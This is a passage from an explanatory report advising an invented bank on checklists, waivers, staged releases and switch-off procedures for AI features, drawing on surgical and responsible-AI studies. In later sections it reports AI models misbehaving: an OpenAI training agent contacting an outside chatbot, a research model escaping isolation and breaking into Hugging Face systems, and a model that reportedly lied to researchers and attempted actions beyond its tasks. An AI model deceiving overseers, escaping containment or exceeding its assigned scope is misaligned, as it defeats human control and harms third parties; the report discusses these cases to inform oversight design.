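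These replies are plausible, but one can explain away any disappointing result by saying that people didn't use the checklist properly, so the replies need separate evidence that proper use matters. *Effects of the Introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on In-Hospital Mortality* (van Klei et al., 2012) provides some from a Dutch university hospital, where staff fully completed only 39 percent of checklists. The odds of dying were less than half as high for patients with a completed checklist as for patients treated before the hospital introduced it, while patients with a partial checklist or none did no better than before. Some of that gap must reflect differences between the patients, because teams are more likely to skip the checklist in an emergency and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had recorded.

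Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist: More Than Checking a Box*, watched 142 operations at a children's hospital whose records showed a completed checklist every time. No team carried out all the steps required before the first cut as the hospital had designed them. Ontario's figures on checklist use came from the same kind of record.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) is the best-designed study, a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties adopted the checklist one after another in random order, so those still waiting served as the comparison. Complications fell from 19.9 percent of 2,212 operations to 11.5 percent of 2,263. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Randomising five specialties protects less against bias than randomising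 thousands of patients, but a general improvement in the hospitals would have shown up in the waiting specialties too.

Abbott and colleagues (2018), in *The Surgical Safety Checklist and Patient Outcomes After Surgery*, pooled 11 studies with about 450,000 patients. The odds of dying were 25 percent lower with a checklist, and the odds of a complication were 27 percent lower. But results varied widely between studies, and most of the studies weren't randomised. One of the 11 was the team's own study of some 45,000 patients, in which checklists were associated with fewer deaths but no fewer complications. This is odd, because preventing complications is the main way a checklist could save a life. It may mean that hospitals that use checklists are better in other ways.

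The surgical checklist probably prevents harm when teams carry out its steps, but how much is uncertain. The bank has most to learn from Ontario, because a company that orders every product team to complete a checklist by a certain date, and then counts the completed forms, has introduced it much as Ontario did.

### Can anyone put the failure as a question?

AI teams know about some of their failures as well as surgeons have long known that sponges get left inside patients, but other failures are new or disputed. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) describe how they made the fairness checklist from which this reference took its rollback item. They worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, first in interviews and then in workshops, where participants stuck notes on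 the draft items and marked which would be easy or hard for their team.

Madaio and colleagues doubt that a yes-or-no question can settle something like fairness, because people disagree about what fairness means and no agreed technical step ensures it. They think structural engineering offers a better model than medicine or aviation. Structural engineers use some checklists to make sure the right people have met to discuss the risks, including risks nobody could have listed beforehand. On this view, an AI ethics checklist may be most useful for starting discussions that wouldn't otherwise happen.

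A list can therefore be used both to check for a known fault and to prompt people to think of new ones. The evidence on prompting includes a classroom study by Johnson and Heidari (2023), *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*. They put 38 students into teams, gave each student a role such as product manager or user representative, and had each team fill in one of three real impact assessments. The forms came from Microsoft, the Canadian government and the US government's council of chief information officers. The imagined product was a lifelike video chatbot. For half the teams, its purpose was to interview job applicants.

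Before and after using the form, the students picked the value they thought most urgent for the product, such as safety or fairness. Half changed their choice. Of the 19 who changed their level of concern about generative AI, 15 became more concerned. The study had no comparison group that spent the same 80-minute class discussing the product without a form, and some people give a different answer when asked twice, so we can't attribute all of these changes to the form. The study also included no significance tests.

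Some of the students' new concerns differed by form, which is harder to attribute to chance or to an hour's conversation. Five students who had used Microsoft's form newly listed stereotyping among their top concerns, and nobody else did. Several who had used the American form began to worry about children, and theirs was the only form with a question about people under 18. Evidently, a form can make people think of a subject. It may also lead them to assume that a subject it omits, such as withholding urgent help in the case of NIST's list, has been dealt with, though the study didn't test that.

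### Did the team forget, or decide?

The surgical checklist mostly reminds people of things they meant to do. In AI companies, many of the gaps result from decisions, and a reminder is of little use when a manager has already decided against the work. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 industry studies, covering work up to August 2025, and found that more than 120 mention companies giving responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners describe having to fit their evaluations into a schedule the product team has already set, so they check for bias only superficially. They often meet resistance from senior managers when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

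Teams sometimes skip a check because they assume it doesn't apply to their system, which is different from forgetting it or deciding to accept the risk. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that was introducing templates and training for responsible AI (RAI). One data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part that helped with her immediate task. Another, asked about possible concerns with a project, replied at once that there were none. Both had assumed, without weighing the risks, that the subject concerned other people's systems, and repeating the question in a checklist is unlikely to change that assumption.

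A checklist could also influence decisions by giving someone the standing to object. Practitioners who worked with Madaio and colleagues said that fairness work in their companies depended on a few passionate individuals and followed no regular process. They thought an official list could help these people if it fitted the team's way of working and the company's culture supported it. If an agenda item at a launch meeting requires the figures, an analyst worried about the feature's effect on immigrants can ask for a document that is due instead of raising a personal concern. The introductions at the start of an operation may work similarly, since a nurse who has already spoken may find it easier to speak up when something looks wrong.

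These were expectations, though, about a checklist that the participants were still helping to write. Deng and colleagues summarise a 2024 follow-up in which Madaio's team observed data scientists and product managers adapting fairness checklist items and building them into their existing tools and routines. Practitioners in the earlier research had rarely used such lists in daily work. Their summary, however, includes no example of a product that turned out differently.

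Adapting a list is probably necessary. After several airline crashes in the 1980s in which crews had misused checklists, researchers found that manufacturers had written many of the lists and airlines had seldom adjusted them. Pilots skipped items they thought another check already covered, and some of those items mattered. But a team that can rewrite its list can also delete the awkward questions. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, point out that designers of such tools face a similar tension. They want a tool to fit into busy developers' existing routines, even though the tool is needed because those routines aren't good enough. The bank could let teams reword items and add their own, but require someone outside the team to agree to any deletion.

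### Looking or ticking

The largest body of evidence on how people fill in an AI checklist comes from researchers, not product teams. EMNLP, a major language technology conference, requires authors to answer 23 questions about their paper, and in 2025 it published the answers for every accepted paper in its two main tracks. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 73,922 of these answers in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*

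All authors must answer the question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" In the main track, 53 percent skipped it. Only 223 of the 1,809 papers seem to have answered "no", so most of the rest presumably chose "not applicable". Authors must explain a "no" but not a "not applicable", so the least informative answer is also the easiest to give.

When authors had to explain a "no" to any of the questions, 44.9 percent wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. Jinnath and Zhao count these explanations as inadequate, which is too harsh on some of them, because a short answer can be complete. Their own appendix gives the eight-word sentence "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example of an explanation, and it would fail their test. But 213 of the 2,074 explanations were blank, and those are inadequate by any measure. On the risk question, about one "no" in six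 had no explanation.

Many checklists also contained contradictory answers. An author might answer that their paper used no datasets, code or models, and then claim to have documented them. The study's abstract gives the share of such checklists as 6 percent, but the detailed results for the main track show 281 of 1,809, or 15.5 percent. Some of these contradictions result from the form's design, since software could easily grey out questions that no longer apply, as Jinnath and Zhao recommend.

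Authors answered "yes" much more often to questions about reproducing their experiments than to questions about ethics, partly because some ethics questions didn't apply to their papers. A paper without human participants, for example, has no reason to describe how it recruited them. But a "yes" about risks is also easier to give without good support than a "yes" about whether the paper reports the model's size, which an author can point to on a page. Some authors supported their "yes" about risks by citing a limitations section that discussed only technical shortcomings, not the people a system might affect.

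One company team that Nahar and colleagues encountered filled in its assessment templates solely to show clients that it had complied, after the work was over and the answers could no longer affect the design. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to try to justify the model. These practitioners already knew which answer they wanted when they looked at the results. The bank therefore needs to choose the measure in advance, as well as the pass mark.

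#### Stories of harm

Nahar and colleagues also tried to get people to look harder for possible harms. They used a language model to write short stories in which a participant's own system hurts somebody in an unexpected way. In their opening example, software that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift, so it keeps postponing maintenance. The lift eventually traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

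The researchers recruited 29 practitioners and screened out volunteers who already had a strong interest in the subject. Each participant filled in part of Microsoft's assessment form for a project of their own without any stories, then filled in another part with two stories beside it. Some participants got vivid stories and the others got plain ones of about the same length.

| | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
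|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes spent with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| New kinds of harm named with stories | 0.31 | 1.38 |

One participant who worked on code generation had called the subject irrelevant to his field and at first recorded no harms. He thought his story "very implausible", but then conceded that his model might well work worse on code with comments in languages other than English.

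Everyone did the part without stories first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the second part. That order can't explain the difference between vivid and plain stories, which is large for so small a study. Naming more harms doesn't necessarily lead to preventing them. Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. All six who had read vivid stories described changes such as stricter checks on training data, while none of the three who had read plain ones reported any specific change. These are self-reports, and people who had made changes were probably more likely to reply.

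The method takes little effort, and the bank already has suitable material. Teams can easily tick off "Does the assistant protect personal data?" without investigating, whereas a paragraph about the woman whose former partner asks the assistant to confirm "our" address makes the reader want to check what the assistant can read.

### What happens after a "no"

A "no" on a surgical checklist usually takes a minute to fix. If the patient hasn't had her antibiotics, the anaesthetist gives them and the operation goes ahead. For a product team, a "no" may mean retraining a model or missing a launch date, so the team has a much stronger reason to argue that the answer is "yes". This may be the biggest obstacle to applying the surgical results to AI.

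The conference does not penalize authors for answering "no". All the published checklists belong to accepted papers, so skipping the question about risks evidently didn't keep those papers out. Jinnath and Zhao also cite an analysis of 10,405 earlier submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. This may be because good papers follow more of the practices on the list. But authors who notice the pattern have an incentive to tick "yes", and some submissions in that analysis had the same answer to every question.

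One of the three forms in the classroom study did attach consequences to answers. The Canadian government's form converts them into a score that determines what precautions the system's owner has to take. A student who found the scoring confusing suggested letting users go back and see which other choices would give a lower score. The student may only have wanted to understand the scoring, but a product team facing a deadline could use that feature to choose answers that lower its score. Another student noticed that the form often asked whether a procedure existed without specifying what it should contain, and accepted one that the organisation had written itself.

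Very few studies have measured whether tools like these change a product. Berman and colleagues reviewed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 responsible-AI tools, from checklists and workshop guides to software. Most focused on whether people could use the tool as its designers intended. Only four directly discussed whether it was effective, and two of those relied on a classroom case study and a series of pilot workshops. Participants usually worked alone on an exercise, whereas a developer who finds a problem at work still has to persuade a manager to act on it. For seven of the tools, the researchers found no evidence that anyone was using them.

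In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) developed a template with 20 practitioners and compliance experts, and 13 people then judged it more complete and broader than an existing kind of report. That finding is useful if the bank needs a template, but, as is typical of such studies, it doesn't show whether a team that uses the template will ship anything different.

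Like the studies of datasheets, the wider literature leaves open how a product would have turned out without a checklist. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, only two ran controlled experiments. Another 106 used interviews, which are a good way to find out why people ignore a checklist but can't show how it changed the product. Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of machine learning, closer to Feature B than to Feature A, and their participants came overwhelmingly from the United States and Europe.

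### The charge of box-ticking

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) summarises two arguments that critics make against AI ethics checklists, then replies to them. The first is that no fixed set of questions can replace ethical judgement, because what matters depends on the situation. A camera in a prison raises different problems from the same camera in a school. The second is that people come to believe they have met the requirement once they finish the list.

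A more damaging version concerns how organisations use the finished form. Deng and colleagues call it "symbolic compliance" and draw on the legal scholar Lauren Edelman's research into American employers. After anti-discrimination laws imposed vague requirements, companies set up personnel procedures, and courts came to treat these as evidence that a company had met its obligations, even where its practices hadn't changed. If the same thing happens with AI, a completed checklist will protect the bank in court even if it doesn't protect customers. Customers might even be worse off, because the time went into paperwork and everyone believes that somebody has checked.

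Nahar and colleagues' findings further support the critics. Six of their participants wrote down no harms when they had only the form, even though they were working on systems they knew well, with a researcher present and nothing else to do.

Prégent and Grinbaum defend checklists on more modest grounds. Their own checklist is deliberately incomplete. It helps people who don't know where to begin on a complicated project, and it reminds them of subjects they might forget. In their training sessions, groups of up to seven people argue about which issues are serious, choose measures to address them, and look for places where one measure undermines another. For example, detailed logs make a system easier to hold to account, but they also store more personal data.

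A defender could also argue that a checklist's effect depends on what teams would do without one. The studies in the review by Deng and colleagues suggest that many would spend the time on the product, though a list might well get in the way of teams that would have spent it in careful reflection. A tick with a name beside it is also a written statement that can turn out to be false, and people who would happily have kept quiet about a problem may hesitate to put something false in writing.

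The critics are right about lists that people fill in alone, after the work is finished, for somebody else's benefit. Ontario's result is about what they would have predicted. Prégent and Grinbaum's reply is a good defence of using a list to start a ninety-minute argument among seven people, but most companies adopt checklists to avoid having that argument every time. Neither side's case applies very well to an item like the overdraft fee, which requires no ethical judgement. Anyone can open the page and easily catch an owner who ticked the item without looking.

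### Which items have evidence behind them

The four premises sort the bank's own items quite sharply:

| Item | Known in advance? | Overlooked, not chosen? | Can someone look? | Cost of a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do all fees on the help pages match the price list? | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the pages | Minutes |
| Is the other account holder's address out of the assistant's reach? | Yes | Yes | Yes, by trying to get it | A day or two |
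| Does Feature B treat recent immigrants who repaid like everyone else? | Yes | Partly | Yes, by running old files | Perhaps months |
| Has the team had enough time to test? | Yes | No | Only at the schedule | The launch date |
| What harm have we not thought of? | No | Yes | No | Unknown |

The surgical evidence favours items like the top two, which name a definite step that everyone agrees on, have an answer a second person can verify, and need little effort to remedy. Even for these items, the evidence is by analogy, since nobody has run a trial like the Norwegian one on software releases.

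The item on immigrants is just as easy to check but much harder to act on, and the surgical studies provide little evidence about items like that. Whether it works will depend on who can hold the release. The question about testing time concerns a manager's decision, so it should go to the person who set the schedule. The last question shouldn't be on a form. The studies of prompting suggest putting it to a group early in the project, with a story or two about the feature, and adding a new item for any harm the group thinks of.

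Another surgical experiment supports using READ-DO lists, which people follow step by step, in emergencies. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating teams through 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest. The teams missed 6 percent of the key steps with a checklist and 23 percent without one. The bank's night shift could rehearse switching off Feature A in the same way.

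The bank can't realistically find out from its own releases whether the whole checklist works. Suppose the checklist had an effect as large as the one in Norway, cutting the share of releases that go seriously wrong from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that, the bank would need about 290 releases with the checklist and 290 without, which would take more than 14 years at 40 AI releases a year. Several companies could pool their results, but they would have to agree on what counts as going wrong and disclose their own failures.

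A simulation would be much quicker. An engineer could plant faults in copies of a feature, such as a wrong fee or a disconnected stop button. Some teams would review the copies with the checklist and others with only the usual launch meeting. Detecting a rise from 40 to 70 percent in the share of faults found would take about 42 faults per group, or rather more if each team reviews several. Half the planted faults should be ones the list doesn't mention. If the teams with the list find more of the listed faults but fewer of the others, the list is drawing their attention away from what it leaves out.

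## How the checks become a decision to ship

Once the product team has completed its checklist, somebody has to decide whether to release the feature, fix it first or drop it. Counting the passes is a poor way to decide, because a feature that passes 19 of 20 items looks nearly ready even if the item it failed is the one about a joint account holder's new address.

The bank can avoid this by sorting its items into blocking and advisory before anyone runs a test. If a blocking item fails, the release stops, and the team can either fix the fault and test again or ask for a waiver, which is written permission to release anyway. An advisory item can fail without stopping the release, but its owner has to write down what the bank will do about the failure and by when.

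### Why blocking items have to be few

Suppose the bank has 12 blocking items, and each wrongly fails a sound feature 5 percent of the time. If these failures are independent, the chance that a sound feature passes all 12 is 0.95¹², or 54 percent. The bank would therefore stop 46 percent of its sound releases.

If there are 40 AI releases a year and perhaps four have a serious fault that the checklist catches, it would stop those four and about 17 sound ones. The manager who handles waiver requests would soon learn that four in five stops are false alarms, and would probably start signing them without reading them. If only four items could block a release, false alarms would fall to about seven a year.

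Real failures often share a cause, such as a badly written set of test messages, so the blocking items would probably stop fewer than 46 percent of sound releases. Some items also fail by chance more often than others. The 300-question fee test that allows no errors would fail a fairly good assistant 26 percent of the time, whereas a tester who looks for an address in the assistant's data will hardly ever report one that isn't there. The bank can therefore use more blocking items if most of them concern facts that someone can inspect.

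It could also agree in advance to allow one retest with fresh questions. A sound feature would then be stopped only if it failed the same item twice, so 12 items would stop 3 percent of sound releases. But a faulty feature with a 5 percent chance of passing an item would now have nearly a 10 percent chance.

### Matching the review to the stakes

A large company can't examine every launch in equal depth. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for pre-release review between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. Employees answer a few factual questions about a launch, and software assigns the requirements that match the answers.

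Microsoft reviews what it calls Sensitive Uses more closely. A feature qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Feature B clearly qualifies because it affects who gets a loan. Feature A also qualifies, although it looks like an ordinary help desk, because it could leak an address and so expose someone to injury.

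The bank could ask product teams specific questions, such as "Can the feature read customers' records?" and "Can it move money?" These are harder to answer wrongly than "Is this feature high-risk?", to which a team might well say no for Feature A. The bank could require a full review after any yes. If every answer is no, as it might be for a tool that tidies up meeting notes, the team's own manager could approve the feature. Someone outside the team should check a sample of the answers, since the team wants to launch.

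### Who signs, who refuses and how a waiver ends

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advice from approval. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. This makes clear who decides, but it also lets the people with the most to gain from a launch overrule the advisers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI was overhauling its safety controls by August 2026.

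The bank could let more people refuse a release than approve one. For Feature A, the head of customer service signs the release, because she is responsible for what happens to customers. The owner of any blocking item can refuse to sign it until the evidence meets the pass mark, and the head of risk can refuse the whole release. An unsigned item counts as a failure, so nobody can bypass a reluctant owner by waiting until she is away.

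Only someone senior to all of them, such as a member of the management board, should grant a waiver. The record should include the failed item and its result, the people who could be harmed, the temporary protection for them, the signer's name and an expiry date. On that date, the bank switches off the affected part of the feature unless the item has since passed. If waivers instead continued until somebody objected, most would become permanent.

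The board should also see a list of open waivers every quarter, with the number of times the bank has waived each item. If the bank has waived the same item on five releases, the pass mark may be wrong, and the bank should change it openly. But five releases without a known injury wouldn't prove that the item is unnecessary. The bank shouldn't waive an item that guards against severe, irreversible harm.

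### The decision on Feature A

Here are the main results for Feature A, which are invented, like the bank.

| Check | Item and pass mark | Type | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | No forbidden refund in 300 attempts | Blocking | None | Pass |
| Harmful output | Other account holder's address out of the assistant's reach | Blocking | Tester can't get it | Pass |
| Harmful output | Number for freezing an account always on screen | Blocking | Present on web and phone | Pass |
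| Harmful output | At most one harmful answer in 600 random conversations | Blocking | None | Pass |
| Harmful output | At most 2% wrongful refusals in 1,000 messages | Advisory | 3.1% | Fail |
| Explanation | All 50 refused refunds come with the rule that blocked them | Advisory | 50 | Pass |
| Override | Night shift stops all refunds within 60 seconds | Blocking | 41 seconds | Pass |
| Override | Night shift reverses 20 dummy refunds | Blocking | 18 reversed | Fail |
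| Training data | Supplier must give 30 days' notice of a new model | Blocking | In the contract | Pass |
| Training data | Supplier states whether it trained on personal data | Advisory | Declined to answer | Fail |

The two refunds that the night shift couldn't reverse had gone to cards that customers had since cancelled. The ledger needs a software change, due in January. A board member grants a waiver until 31 January 2027, provided the bank holds every refund for 24 hours so that staff can still cancel it. If the night shift hasn't passed a new drill by then, the refund tool is turned off and the assistant sends refund requests to staff.

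The wrongful refusals would affect about 6,200 conversations a month at full traffic. The team adds a button for reaching a person below every refusal, and it isn't allowed to widen the release until the wrongful refusal rate is under 2 percent. The bank can't make the supplier answer the question about personal data, so it records that the supplier wouldn't answer and will raise the matter when the contract comes up for renewal.

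The decision is to release Feature A to 5 percent of customers. The head of customer service also writes a paragraph explaining why these results, taken together, justify that. This paragraph is a very small safety case. It is more useful to a colleague who disagrees than a list of passed checks, because the colleague can challenge its reasoning.

### Starting with 5 percent of customers

A staged release gives a feature to a small share of users first and expands to more users as results come in. For Feature A, 5 percent of traffic is 10,000 conversations a month. The 600 tests produced no harmful answers, which puts the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers at 0.5 percent. At that rate, the feature could give up to 50 harmful answers a month at this stage, compared with up to 1,000 at full release.

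The first stage also provides a much larger test. If staff read all 10,000 conversations and find no harmful answers, the bound falls to 3/10,000, or 0.03 percent. That would still allow up to 60 harmful answers a month at full traffic. At two minutes per conversation, the reading takes about 333 hours, or a month's work for two people.

The calculation assumes that the bank picks the customers at random, because volunteers may be better than most people at using a chatbot. It treats the conversations as independent, although one customer may have several about the same problem. It also assumes that the readers recognise every harmful answer. If they notice only 80 percent, the bound is nearly 0.04 percent, or 75 a month. Finally, it assumes that neither the feature nor the kinds of questions customers ask will change when the release widens. A trial in December would include few questions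 about annual tax statements, so a fault in those answers might not appear until spring.

Even 10,000 conversations contain few of the rarest and most serious kinds. During the month, about 20 customers would report a fraud in progress. If the assistant handled all 20 properly, its true failure rate on such reports could still be as high as 14 percent, so the phone number has to stay on the screen regardless of the first stage's results.

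The bank should write down its rule for expanding the release before any customer uses the feature. Four harmful answers in 10,000 conversations would raise the upper bound on the harmful-answer rate to about 0.09 percent, or about 180 harmful answers a month at full traffic. That may be tolerable if the answers get a fee slightly wrong, but not if they accuse a shop of fraud, so the rule has to depend on the kind of harm.

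Microsoft released Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. In May, it released Copilot Health, which answers questions about users' medical records, to selected American adults because its pre-release user research had covered that group. The bank could likewise keep Feature A from business customers until it has tested it on their questions.

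A staged release is less useful for Feature B. Five percent of its traffic is 250 applications a month, and the bank won't know for years whether the borrowers repay. In a first stage, the bank can check whether reviewers have enough time and whether applicants understand their letters, but not whether the recommendations are right.

### What reopens the checklist

A decision to release applies only to the version that the bank tested and the customers it had in mind. Some changes require new tests before they reach customers, and an incident requires new tests immediately.

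| What happens | What the bank does again |
|---|---|
| The supplier brings out a new model version | Every test of the assembled feature, the questions to the supplier, and the 5 percent stage |
| The team changes the instructions | The tests for harmful answers, forbidden refunds and wrongful refusals |
| The assistant gets a new tool | The harm table first, then drills for stopping and undoing what the tool does |
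| New kinds of customer get access | Random-sample tests with their messages, and the test of whether they understand the answers |
| An incident occurs | The item that should have caught it, or a new item if none existed |

Some small changes to the instructions are harmless, but a single line can favour paying out, as the instruction to settle complaints in the first conversation does. Teams will want an exception for small changes, so the bank could run a short set of automatic tests after every edit and keep the full set for edits that concern money, personal data or refusals.

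After an incident, the bank also has to find out who else the fault affected, which depends on logs it set up before release. Microsoft describes a case where outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the main audit log. Microsoft could still investigate because a separate logging system had captured the activity. It searched more than 90 million log entries and found no evidence of harm to customers.

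### Rolling back and switching off

The bank can roll Feature A back to an earlier version only if it has stored that version's instructions, help pages and tool settings together, and the supplier still offers the earlier model. The first release has no earlier version, so the bank can only switch the feature off, which leaves customers without it.

In December 2024, an Apple AI feature that condensed groups of iPhone notifications into a single line displayed, under the BBC's name, the false claim that the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive had shot himself. After the BBC complained, Apple promised to make it clearer when a notification was a summary. In January 2025, about a month after the complaint, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps but left them on for other apps.

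Suspending the summaries was a better remedy than labeling them, because a label would have done little for someone who read the false headline and believed it. Apple could suspend only the news summaries because it could control summaries by type of app. But it delivered the suspension in a software update, first to people testing the next version and later that month to everyone else, so a phone kept producing news summaries until its owner installed the update. The bank should put its switches on its own servers, with separate switches for the refund tool and the whole assistant.

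Deciding to switch an AI feature off can take longer than switching it off. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot on 20 September 2026. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A similar delay at the bank would let nearly 700 more conversations through. The night shift therefore needs written conditions for switching the feature off, such as two confirmed forbidden refunds in an hour, and permission to act on them without calling anyone.

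OpenAI's central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. For research on OpenAI's most advanced models, output also stops if the control system breaks down. The bank could copy both properties for refunds.

The bank also has to decide what customers get if it switches the assistant off. At 5 percent of traffic, six or seven people could take over by phone. If all 200,000 conversations a month moved to the phones, at five minutes each, they would take almost 17,000 hours, or about 130 full-time staff. A bank that has already closed its call centre will be very reluctant to switch the assistant off, which is a good reason to keep the phone team until the later stages are finished.

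### What Microsoft and OpenAI make binding

Microsoft mainly reviews products and uses. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission defines restricted uses, on which the company places specific limits, and sensitive uses, which teams must report to its Office of Responsible AI. When Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, a restricted use cannot go ahead. Teams must also document the remaining risk and their reason for proceeding. The bank's waiver record serves the same purpose but adds an expiry date.

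Microsoft's chapter on releases gives the number of reviews, including more than 450 of Sensitive Uses in the year to June 2026, but not how many ended in a delay or a refusal. It also describes the 2,500 generative AI cases as submissions "to receive guidance from experts", which could mean anything from a veto to non-binding advice. In 2023, however, Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported that the company had turned down a Californian police department that wanted real-time face recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras.

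OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞, a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, though apparently it doesn't have to check every one.

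Safety cases are a more demanding standard. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. They were a goal at that point, whereas the review between stages is a requirement in the November account.

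OpenAI has refused at least one major release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and attempted actions outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had been expected to launch it in October, so the refusal came late and probably cost a good deal.

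These cases show that both companies sometimes say no, but there are too few to show how often. Even a known rate would be hard to interpret, because a company with few refusals might have weak reviewers, or teams that fix problems before the review. The bank can learn more from its own records if it counts delays, refusals and waivers separately and notes what changed after each.

### Should the effort go into monitoring instead?

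Some people would put less effort into checks before release and more into monitoring afterwards. Microsoft describes its work as shifting "from release and point-in-time assessments toward continuous governance". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring and incident investigations among the evidence for its risk assessments.

For some faults this is clearly the cheaper approach. Suppose the assistant misquotes a fee by €15 in one conversation in 10,000. The bank would need about 30,000 test conversations and 1,000 hours of reading to be fairly sure of catching the error before release. After a full release, it would happen 20 times a month. If one affected customer in five complained, the bank would probably hear about it within a couple of weeks, and repaying a month's losses would cost €300.

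The same reasoning fails for the joint account holder's address, because the first case monitoring detects may be a woman whose former partner has already found her. It also fails for harm that nobody reports. A creditworthy applicant whom Feature B wrongly declines will usually assume the bank was right, so complaints could stay low for years while the feature keeps rejecting good borrowers.

Some harm also happens before release, when a launch-day review would come too late. In July 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI research model that the company didn't plan to release got around its isolation during a security evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI has since relied mostly on isolating and monitoring models for protection during research. The bank can take a similar precaution by connecting the refund tool to the dummy ledger before the first test.

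The bank should therefore divide its effort according to whether it would notice a harm in time and could repair it. Checks for wrong fees and clumsy refusals can mostly wait for the 5 percent stage, as long as somebody reads the conversations. Checks on the address and the fraud reports, and nearly all of Feature B's checks, need to happen before release.
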